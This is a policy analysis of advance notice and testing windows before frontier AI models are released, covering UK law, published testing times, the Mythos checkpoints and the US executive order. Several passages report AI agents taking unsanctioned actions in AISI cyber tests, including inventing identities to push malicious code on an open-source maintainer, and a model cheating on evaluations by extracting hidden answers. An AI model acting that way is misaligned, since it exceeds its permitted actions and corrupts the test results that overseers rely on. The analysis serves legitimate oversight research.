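# Advance notice and testing time before a frontier AI model is released: what a UK regime should fix

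## Why a power to test needs a duty to notify, and what UK law provides now

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A small number of companies build such models, most with headquarters in the United States or China. A developer can release a model by opening it to selected customers, opening it to everyone, or publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download. Before release, the developer runs its own safety tests, and some developers also let outsiders look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon.

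The main outside tester of AI models in the UK is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines models by agreement with their developers. Through 2026, MPs, peers and research groups pressed ministers to put this testing on a legal footing, usually by giving a public authority the power to demand access to a model. The authority could use that power only on models it knew about, and developers decide who knows about a model before its release. A law meant to ensure testing before release therefore also has to set how much notice developers must give.

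### A demand served on launch day

If a law lets an authority demand access to a new model but doesn't require developers to announce it, the authority has to identify the model, name it in a formal demand and serve the demand on a company that may have no office in the UK. The company then has to reply, and its engineers have to set up working access before testing can begin. Suppose a model launches on a Monday, the authority serves its demand only two days later, the company takes the ten working days the law allows for a reply, and the tests take two weeks. The testers would finish thirty days after the launch, and customers would have had the model throughout.

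Quicker paperwork would shorten the thirty days, but not below the length of the tests. The authority could not avoid the problem by buying a subscription, because customers receive the model with its safeguards on. AISI ran agents (models that act through software tools) in 122 cyber tests on 25–28 July 2026, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). To measure the most the models could do, it gave them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. eWeek's staff pointed out that these results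 carry over poorly to ordinary customer use, but they do show that serious testing needs a kind of access that a customer's account does not provide.

Late tests still have some value when a model runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the service. They have much less value when the developer has published the weights. According to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, MPs heard in autumn 2026 that some models cannot reliably be recalled once people have copied and distributed them widely. If a tester reports a danger on day thirty, it may therefore be too late for anyone to remove it.

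### Notice, access and permission

Proposals for a UK law tend to run together three requirements that a legislator can impose separately.

A notification duty requires a developer to tell an authority about a step it has taken or plans to take. The notice period runs from a valid notification to the earliest date on which the step is allowed or planned to happen. A notification duty alone leaves the developer free to release the model on the planned date, even if the authority objects.

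Access to the model means accounts and permissions, and perhaps also a version with fewer safeguards or help from the developer's engineers. The testing window is the time before release when outside testers have working access. It is shorter than the notice period because the two sides need some days to arrange access, and the testers need some days at the end to write up their findings while the developer can still act on them.

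Permission governs whether a model can be released. The strongest version is a standstill, which legally bars release until the notice period ends or the authority clears the model. A weaker version lets the authority forbid a release that would otherwise go ahead.

A law that gives the authority access but not notice produces the thirty-day example above. With notice but not access, the authority knows the release date but can only read the developer's own documents. With both, but no requirement for permission, testers can finish in time and hand over their findings, but the developer can still release the model. That combination may still be worth having, since a developer that ignores a written warning takes a legal and commercial risk. Requiring permission without notice is the oddest combination, because the regulator could forbid a release but might first learn of it from the launch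 announcement.

### What AISI does and does not decide

The government set up AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Its American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), which implies a budget of about $80 million for AISI. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told MPs on 8 July 2026 that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI already gave the institute access to their recent core frontier models before deployment, eWeek reported. In May he had implied a longer list, telling the Commons that AISI was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with "all the frontier companies" before deployment, according to Westminster Brief's record.

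AISI's legal position is much weaker than its technical one. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) says that "AISI is not a regulator" and that a voluntary system gives no assurance that AISI will see new models before launch, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about safety. AISI decides what to test for and what to report to ministers. The developer decides whether and when to hand over a model, and whether to release it afterwards. In the last section's terms, AISI has access by consent, gets notice as a by-product of that access, and has no say over permission. In October, ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported that AISI had "once again" received access to major US models before their release.

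### From the 2024 manifesto to December 2026

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 general election promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month repeated the intention in softer words and listed no AI bill. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, published shortly before the Seoul AI summit of May 2024, had already called for new statutory powers to replace AISI's voluntary approach. At one stage, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, ministers were preparing a bill on the public-safety risks of frontier AI.

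No such bill reached Parliament. On 20 May 2026 the Liberal Democrat technology spokesperson asked in the Commons where the bill was, and Narayan replied that the government had delivered 75% of its AI opportunities action plan. In the Lords on 4 June, a peer complained that ministers were legislating across sectors on cyber security but hesitating to do the same for AI safety (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

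In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that UK law on AI was patchy, with no single body to coordinate it. The committee also said regulators lacked the power to test AI systems before release, according to LBC's *UK 'ill-euipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI*. It recommended an AI Act and a statutory body that could test systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones, according to the lawyers Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) in *AI & Human Rights*, who gave 14 November as the date for the government's reply. Narayan (2026) wrote to the chair of the business committee on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but offered no timetable. At the start of December 2026 the UK still had no frontier AI bill.

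### The AI clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The nearest thing to legislation is a cyber security bill. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill amends the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which set security duties for essential and digital services, according to the UK government's *Summary of the Bill*. It cleared the Commons on 16 June 2026 and went through committee in the Lords on 1 and 3 September, according to the UK Parliament's page for the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Peers pushed it towards AI. Lord Tarassenko sought three amendments on statutory powers for AISI, and Lord Birt proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience, which the government rejected, according to Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK*. By early September ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose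 serious national security risks, as Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*.

On 19 October the government tabled its own clause on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a narrow official purpose, which is to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them happening again, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical piece in the magazine UnHerd, describes very broad discretion for ministers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to run their own tests, and impose sanctions on those that refuse. Both accounts may be fair, because governments often take a wide power for a limited purpose and leave the limits to regulations. The promise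 of secondary legislation suggests that much of the clause's scope is still to be decided.

Neither Smith nor Telecompaper reports that the clause requires a developer to tell an authority about a coming release. The route into the regime that Smith describes also gives little early warning. A model and its developer could fall within the Bill as a critical supplier when an energy company or data centre uses the model or builds on its open weights, but by then the model is already in use. Ministers might then be able to inspect the developer's next model before release, but they would first have to find out that it existed.

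Smith also complained that the clause would get too little scrutiny. The government had introduced it at the last substantive stage for amendments, so Monday 26 October was probably the only real chance for either House to examine it. The Bill was still not law on 1 December, when Downing Street was promising to pass it and to table a further amendment on a review of whether government services should come under the new rules.

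### What the Commons committee asked for

*Guardrails for growth*, which the business committee published on 18 November as HC 689, goes further than anything in the Bill. It lists ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. The second is the lack of statutory powers for model access, and the fifth is the absence of safety evidence before release. Others cover internal deployment (a developer's use of a model in its own work), the power to halt deployment, and irreversible releases.

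According to SCL, the committee wants to fill the gaps with an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. The regulator could require independent checks of developers' safety claims, halt high-risk training or testing, postpone or ban a deployment, and suspend a service whose risks cannot be controlled. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators meaningful access, and a material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a fresh assessment.

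The committee's scheme provides for access and permission, but neither its summary nor SCL's account sets a number of days for these or for notice. Yet several of the proposals cannot work without notice. A regulator can delay a deployment only if it hears of the plan beforehand, and it can order a reassessment after a material change only if somebody reports the change. Under the proposals, ministers would set the limits on acceptable risk, AISI would supply the technical evidence and the new regulator would enforce. A notification to the regulator would therefore have to reach AISI's testers before testing could start, which would use up part of the notice period. Departments customarily have two months to answer a select committee, so the formal reply would be due in mid-January 2027.

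The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told the Liaison Committee of select committee chairs on 30 November that AI was at a tipping point, and he read out parts of a letter in which AISI warned, with much uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI and a plan to agree a "Manchester Compact" during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. Of the four guardrails in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, two come close to the subject of notice: developers should be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. Domestically, though, Burnham "asked" companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help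 with evaluation. The only deadline in the statement is the Bill's 24-hour limit for reporting serious cyber attacks, which starts after the harm has occurred.

### The ministers' case for voluntary testing

Narayan's defence of the present system rests partly on existing law. He told the Commons in May that regulators oversee AI where people use it, and the Crime and Policing Act 2026 gives ministers power to bring unregulated chatbots under rules on illegal content. He also cited AISI's voluntary work with Anthropic on its Mythos model before deployment. In July, however, he told MPs that legislation could eventually form part of the approach, and in an October speech he promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

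This reflects a worry that the UK cannot risk annoying the companies. Smith argued that the UK depends on American and Chinese models because it has no frontier general-purpose developer of its own. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the US, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU.

Critics reply that the arrangement binds no one. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro that the October announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that in July the institute called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, and described AISI as disconnected from regulatory action. The Labour MP Anneliese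 Dodds said that AISI's analysis before release had not stopped the Grok chatbot from producing over 3 million sexualised images. Narayan answered that many of those images were illegal and that the government would enforce the law. Neither he nor Dodds said what AISI had tested Grok for, so the episode is weak evidence about the quality of AISI's work, but it is better evidence that the developer keeps the decision to release when a test has no consequences attached.

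The ministers' case is weaker on notice than on access. Laws that regulate AI at the point of use are designed to apply after release. Cooperation has produced access, perhaps better than a hostile company would give under compulsion, but developers choose the dates. The 7% figure deserves some weight, but it describes a period when the UK had no frontier AI statute, so it must have other causes. A duty only to notify would probably add little to the burden on companies, since a company close to launch already has a planned date.

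The better objection is practical. Ludlam and colleagues report a concern in the technology sector that AI never reaches the market in a final version, because developers keep updating it. A notification duty would therefore have to specify which updates count as a new release.

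## Voluntary testing before release: how much time outside testers have had

In October 2025 Narayan told MPs that AISI had tested more than 30 models since November 2023, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He did not say how long AISI had spent with any of them. Developers and testers have published testing times for a minority of models. Most of those published since the start of 2025 fall between three working days and two weeks.

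Four outside testers appear most often in the public record. AISI had begun testing models before release by February 2024, according to its own progress reports. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. The two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024. METR, an American non-profit, measures how much work a model can do on its own. Apollo Research looks for signs that a model deceives its users or developers.

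### The published windows

Most of the dates come from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests and safeguards. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects those available up to April 2026. miclchen did the research with an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, spot-checked the results and advised readers to check the originals, so the rows below that depend on this list are less certain than the rest.

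The other rows rest on the testers' own accounts. METR described its access to GPT-4.5, published a dated log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and reported on GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). The sources for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview are two AISI posts, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and the later *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. In the table, "not disclosed" means the cited account gives no length of access, and a dash means it gives no detail on the point.

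| Model and release date | Tester | Time with the model | Version and access | Reported limits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Not disclosed; recruiting began in August 2022 | – | – | miclchen |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside testing groups | "A number of weeks" | February 2024 checkpoint, no view of its internals | – | miclchen |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Outside experts | About 2.5 months before release (inferred) | Snapshots from several stages of training | – | miclchen |
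| GPT-4.5, 27 February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint | – | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work took one week | – | – | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, 16 April 2025 | METR | 15 days | – | – | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | AISI | Under a week, from 22 September | Early snapshot | Anthropic acknowledged "fairly short notice" | miclchen |
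| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo Research | Under a week | – | – | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 19 November 2025 | METR | 10 days to a draft report | Two checkpoints, the second final; visible reasoning | Read only a sample of the reasoning; no like-for-like test with OpenAI's agent software | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | AISI | 8 days, from 13 November | Pre-release snapshot | – | miclchen, AISI |
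| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | One week | – | At least 2–3 days went on attacking the model's safeguards | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | – | – | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | One week | – | – | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | Not disclosed; first checkpoint on 24 January | Two checkpoints | No formal assessment | miclchen |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 (selected partners) | AISI | Not disclosed | Earlier checkpoint than the one AISI tested in May | Simulated networks had no active defenders | AISI, AISI |
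| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio (biosecurity testers) | 8 days, 2–9 April | Two pre-release checkpoints | – | miclchen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June 2026 (limited preview) | METR | Not disclosed | Final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, raw reasoning | No robust measurement of ability | METR |

These figures don't all measure the same thing. METR's seven days with GPT-4.5 run from the handover to the release, AISI's three days with Opus 4.6 are working days, and miclchen inferred the GPT-4o figure from the dates of a longer exercise. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks. None of the 2025 or 2026 windows stated in the table is that long.

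### What fits into ten days

METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for long programming tasks, is the most detailed public account of how testers use a testing window. OpenAI gave METR an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025. The next day METR gained access to the model's visible reasoning and sent OpenAI a list of questions, such as whether training had given the model any reason to hide its abilities. OpenAI supplied a second checkpoint on 7 November, answered the most important questions on 10 November, and told METR on 11 November that the second checkpoint was final.

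On 12 November OpenAI warned METR that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report two days later and published on 19 November. Unless METR says otherwise, the published results come from tests run after the warning. METR therefore had at most a week for those tests, including about two days before it sent the draft.

METR still concluded that the model was a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5, but it acknowledged gaps in its testing. It read only 81 transcripts with visible reasoning and hoped to cover all its main tests in future. It ran OpenAI's own agent software on a different set of tasks from its main tests, so it couldn't properly compare the results. It also took OpenAI's answers to its questions on trust.

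A short window limits testers more when they also have to design the tests, as they do when they face a new kind of risk or a model that behaves in a new way. Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, ten days before release. According to Anthropic's system card, as miclchen quotes it, Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. METR could complete the work in its log partly because it had already built its task suite and used it on earlier models.

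### The Financial Times report of April 2025

Complaints about short testing periods first drew wide attention on 11 April 2025, when the Financial Times published the accounts of eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing. They said OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to assess its latest models, and that the testing was less thorough and had fewer resources, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4 was tested for six months before its release in 2023. Some testers had less than a week for the forthcoming o3, and one called the approach "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

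The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relates two specific complaints from the newspaper's sources. OpenAI had promised to test for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, by fine-tuning its models, which means training them further on specialist data to see what a determined misuser could get from them. The sources said it had done so only with older and weaker models. A former technical employee also called it bad practice to test checkpoints that OpenAI went on developing afterwards.

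OpenAI replied that automated tests had sped up the work and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no common standard required fine-tuning. It released o3 on 16 April, five days after the article appeared (OpenAI, 2025).

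The contrast between six months and a few days is weaker than it looks, because the six months cover all the testing of GPT-4, while the few days are what particular groups had with o3. OpenAI's system card, as quoted by miclchen, gives 15 days for METR's work on o3 and its smaller companion o4-mini. According to the LessWrong post *o3 is not being released to the public*, OpenAI had also invited outside safety researchers to apply for early access to its next models well before o3 came out, though that doesn't show how long anyone had with the released version. The complaint that testing time has shrunk has better support than the specific numbers, because METR reported under its own name that it had only a week with GPT-4.5 that February.

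Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said OpenAI had given outside evaluators a lot more access than usual to its next flagship, GPT-5, and that this had made the evaluation more meaningful, according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls the exercise "a big step forward", partly because OpenAI answered METR's new checklist of questions. Microsoft's testers spent several weeks with various checkpoints, but Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI and so hardly an outsider.

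### Whether windows lengthened in 2026

The 2026 figures do not show a lasting improvement. AISI had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, eight days with Opus 4.5 in November, and three working days with Opus 4.6 the following February. In April SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, about as long as METR had with GPT-4.5 more than a year earlier. In September some developers withheld models from AISI altogether.

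Less information is available about testing time after April. METR published a report on GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, the day OpenAI opened the model to a small group of customers, but didn't say how long it had had access. The quality of the access had clearly improved. METR received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual guardrails), the model's raw reasoning and a guide to running it in OpenAI's agent software.

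Better access did not produce a usable measurement. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours, when it discarded those attempts. METR endorsed none of these estimates. It judged that the model did not reach OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI supplied.

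METR did not blame a shortage of time, and a longer window would not by itself have settled how to score attempts in which the model cheated. But cheating does make testing take longer, because testers now have to read through what a model did before they can trust its score. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

OpenAI claimed in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in its safeguards. When it opened the model to everyone, it called the preceding months' work its "most extensive evaluation period yet". Neither phrase refers to a period set aside for outside testers. According to the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company had started with a limited preview at the US government's request. A staged release of this kind gives testers more time before the general public gets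 the model, but no extra time before the first customers do.

Some outside scrutiny came after release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. It wrote a report on the risk that the model might sabotage work it was trusted with, and shared an unredacted version, dated 11 February, with METR. METR (2026) published its review on 12 March, five weeks after the release.

### Two rounds of tests on Claude Mythos Preview

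The dispute about checkpoints in the Financial Times report was hard to judge in 2025 because outsiders rarely tested two versions of the same model. AISI did so in spring 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a scheme for securing important software, because the model was good at breaking into computer systems.

AISI tested Mythos Preview on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control systems, and it got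 stuck in the ordinary IT part of that network.

In May AISI published results for a newer checkpoint, which it had received after the first round. This checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model "can also meaningfully change our estimates of frontier capabilities".

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguishes an early internal checkpoint from a much stronger April version. Anthropic gave the April version to the Glasswing partners on 7 April, and AISI published its results for that version about a month later, in May. AISI's pre-release tests had therefore measured a weaker model than the one the partners received.

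With only ten attempts per version, the jump from three successes to six could be luck. If the two versions were equally able, chance would split nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate of roughly 7% to 65%. AISI would need about 40 attempts with each model to have a good chance of distinguishing a 30% success rate from a 60% one.

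Other evidence makes luck less likely to be the whole explanation. The newer checkpoint also completed "Cooling Tower", which no model had done before. Epoch combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and estimated that the April version was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. It judged the early version very close to GPT-5.5. Epoch's index includes AISI's simulations, so the two are not fully independent, but much of the gain came from benchmarks that other groups built.

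Further training tends to add ability, so a finding that a model can't do something is reliable only until the next checkpoint, while a finding that it can usually holds for later versions. Safety decisions often rest on findings that a model can't do something. OpenAI's assurance that its checkpoints were nearly identical to its released models may have been true of o3, but testers can't assume the same of every model.

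Developers and testers face a trade-off between starting on an early checkpoint, which gives testers more days, and waiting for the final one, which lets them test the model that will be released. A possible compromise, based on METR's log, is for testers to get their methods working on an early version and repeat the decisive tests on the final one. This works only if the developer says which version is final and leaves enough days to repeat the tests.

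### Who opens the window, and what closes it

Because the testing is voluntary, it starts when the developer hands over a model. In the Codex-Max case, OpenAI chose the day, replaced the checkpoint and declared the replacement final. Developers have practical reasons to wait, since an early checkpoint may be unstable and setting up outside access takes engineers away from preparing the launch. Whatever the reason, a late start leaves testers with less time.

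The closest thing to an agreed rule on outside testing is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deploying them and to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". The evaluators may be independent third parties, the companies' home governments or other bodies those governments deem appropriate. The four companies named above are American, so this wording does not guarantee AISI a role. The companies also promised to explain how outsiders take part in their risk assessments, "if at all". They did not agree to hand over a model by a set date, give testers a minimum number of days, or wait for the results.

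The time for testing ends at launch, because a developer can act on a warning most easily before customers have the model. In line with this, METR dated its reports on o1-preview, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to the day OpenAI released each model, according to the list in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But its report on GPT-4o came out almost three months after launch.

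Competition tends to discourage developers from delaying a launch. The Financial Times's sources said OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with rivals such as Meta, Google and xAI. When a checkpoint arrives late or turns out to have a bug, the developer can either delay the launch or accept less testing time, and it alone bears the losses from a delay.

### What testers are free to say

The people best placed to judge whether testers had enough time often can't speak freely. The Financial Times kept its sources anonymous, which protected them but prevented readers from checking what each had seen. People unhappy with a company's testing are also more likely than satisfied ones to talk to a reporter.

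METR publishes under its own name, but it worked on both GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve each report. METR says the reviewers checked for confidential information and that it did not change its conclusions or tone at their request. It considers such reviews reasonable and supports the arrangement as a way to try out methods before a formal oversight system exists. It also says that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and that the public should not treat METR's work as "robust formal oversight".

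Testers also depend on developers for future access. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. Without a developer's cooperation, a tester can examine a model only once it is public, as METR did with the Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. METR reports no pressure over its findings, but if a tester complains publicly about a three-day window, the same company will decide how long its next one is.

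The published windows are also a selected group, because developers have more reason to disclose a month of testing than two days. The typical window may therefore be shorter than the table suggests, though some long windows could also be missing, since AISI rarely publishes dates. Of the more than 30 models that AISI had tested by October 2025, miclchen found a stated length of access for one, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

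## The United States: review before release, and the weeks when UK testers lost access

Most of the models whose testing windows are known come from American companies, so the US government can ask for a model before any foreign tester sees it. CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, does this by agreement with developers. On 5 May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which built on earlier partnerships that it had renegotiated. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent body, the federal standards institute NIST. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, and evaluators from other agencies can take part.

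NIST's announcement does not specify a number of days, set a deadline for developers to hand over a model, or make release depend on the test results. A number of days first appeared a month later, in a presidential order.

### The 30 days in Executive Order 14409

An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 instructs federal agencies to design a voluntary review for AI developers (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). Agencies must develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet the threshold, after consulting officials including the National Cyber Director, who heads the White House office for cyber policy.

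Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building is covered. If it is, they can give the government access "for a period of up to 30 days" before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that handed over its model three days before release would still comply with the order. The period also ends when the first partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. For that reason, *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, from the law firm Fenwick, expected general release to be delayed by more than 30 days in practice. If the government used all 30 days, it would have about twice the 15 days METR had with o3, the longest exact figure published for an outside tester since the start of 2025.

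The 30-day figure came out of a negotiation. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Defense One (2026) also reported an earlier outline with a 90-day period. Neither explains the choice of 30, so the figure is poor evidence of how long testing takes.

The order does not require developers to notify the government before a release. A developer that never asks whether its model is covered breaks no rule, and the government learns of a planned release only if the developer tells it or the news leaks. The threshold also concerns only cyber abilities, so as the order is worded, it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking.

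The order also leaves CAISI's role unclear. In May, NIST had described CAISI as industry's main point of contact for testing. Under the order, the NSA decides what is covered and the Commerce Department is consulted. People told the Wall Street Journal that some officials thought the order assigned CAISI's existing work to a new group, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

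### A framework that few people have read

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On Monday 3 August, an unnamed White House official said the agencies had met the deadline, but the White House would not disclose the framework's contents or say when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through the document with companies the next day. Almost everything known about its contents comes from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters.

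According to those people, the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk". Various officials conduct the review, and no single agency is in charge. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took this to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, the framework restricts internal deployment while the government tests, which few other proposals do.

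Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible, rather than early checkpoints. That would avoid the problem AISI had with Mythos Preview, when the version it tested before release was weaker than the one partners received. But unless the developer delayed its launch, the government would usually get fewer than 30 days with a version that close to release.

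The exclusion of open models matters more for safety, because developers cannot recall them. Nolan pointed out that this exclusion also covers the Chinese developers Washington worries about most, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

A month later, the companies were still unsure of the rules. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that they had not been allowed to scan or photograph the final document and were working largely from memory. Its sources said nobody had settled how a company should approach the government, who would review the models, or what counted as a covered model. One source said the government was in effect telling developers that they would know a new frontier model when they were making one. In practice, then, the developer's own judgement triggers the review.

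### Whether release waits for the review

On paper, the order's section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing an AI model. The law firm WilmerHale, in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), also read it as a scheme that relies on incentives to take part and doesn't make public release conditional on approval.

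In June, however, the government delayed or interrupted two releases. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to bar anyone who was not a US national from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies, and Anthropic suspended access in response, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported. He lifted the remaining restrictions on both models on 30 June.

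The second case was OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit the model to government-approved partners before a wider release, according to a single unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the substance. In a blog post quoted by *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, it called the limited release a short-term step and wrote that "this kind of government access process" should not become the long-term default.

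A White House official later told CNBC that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* contrasted that statement with reports that developers would need explicit government approval for their lists of early partners. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told Nolan that the arrangement was a "de facto licensing regime". That overstates the law, since no rule stops a developer from refusing, but a company that has watched the government cut off a competitor's foreign users overnight has a strong reason to take part.

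In these accounts, the Office of the National Cyber Director has more influence than the order gives it. Under the order, its head advises on which models are covered and on the design of the framework, but the office cannot tell a developer when to release a model or whom to show it to. Its requests about GPT-5.6, and later about British testers, were apparently not binding, and they are publicly known only through unnamed sources.

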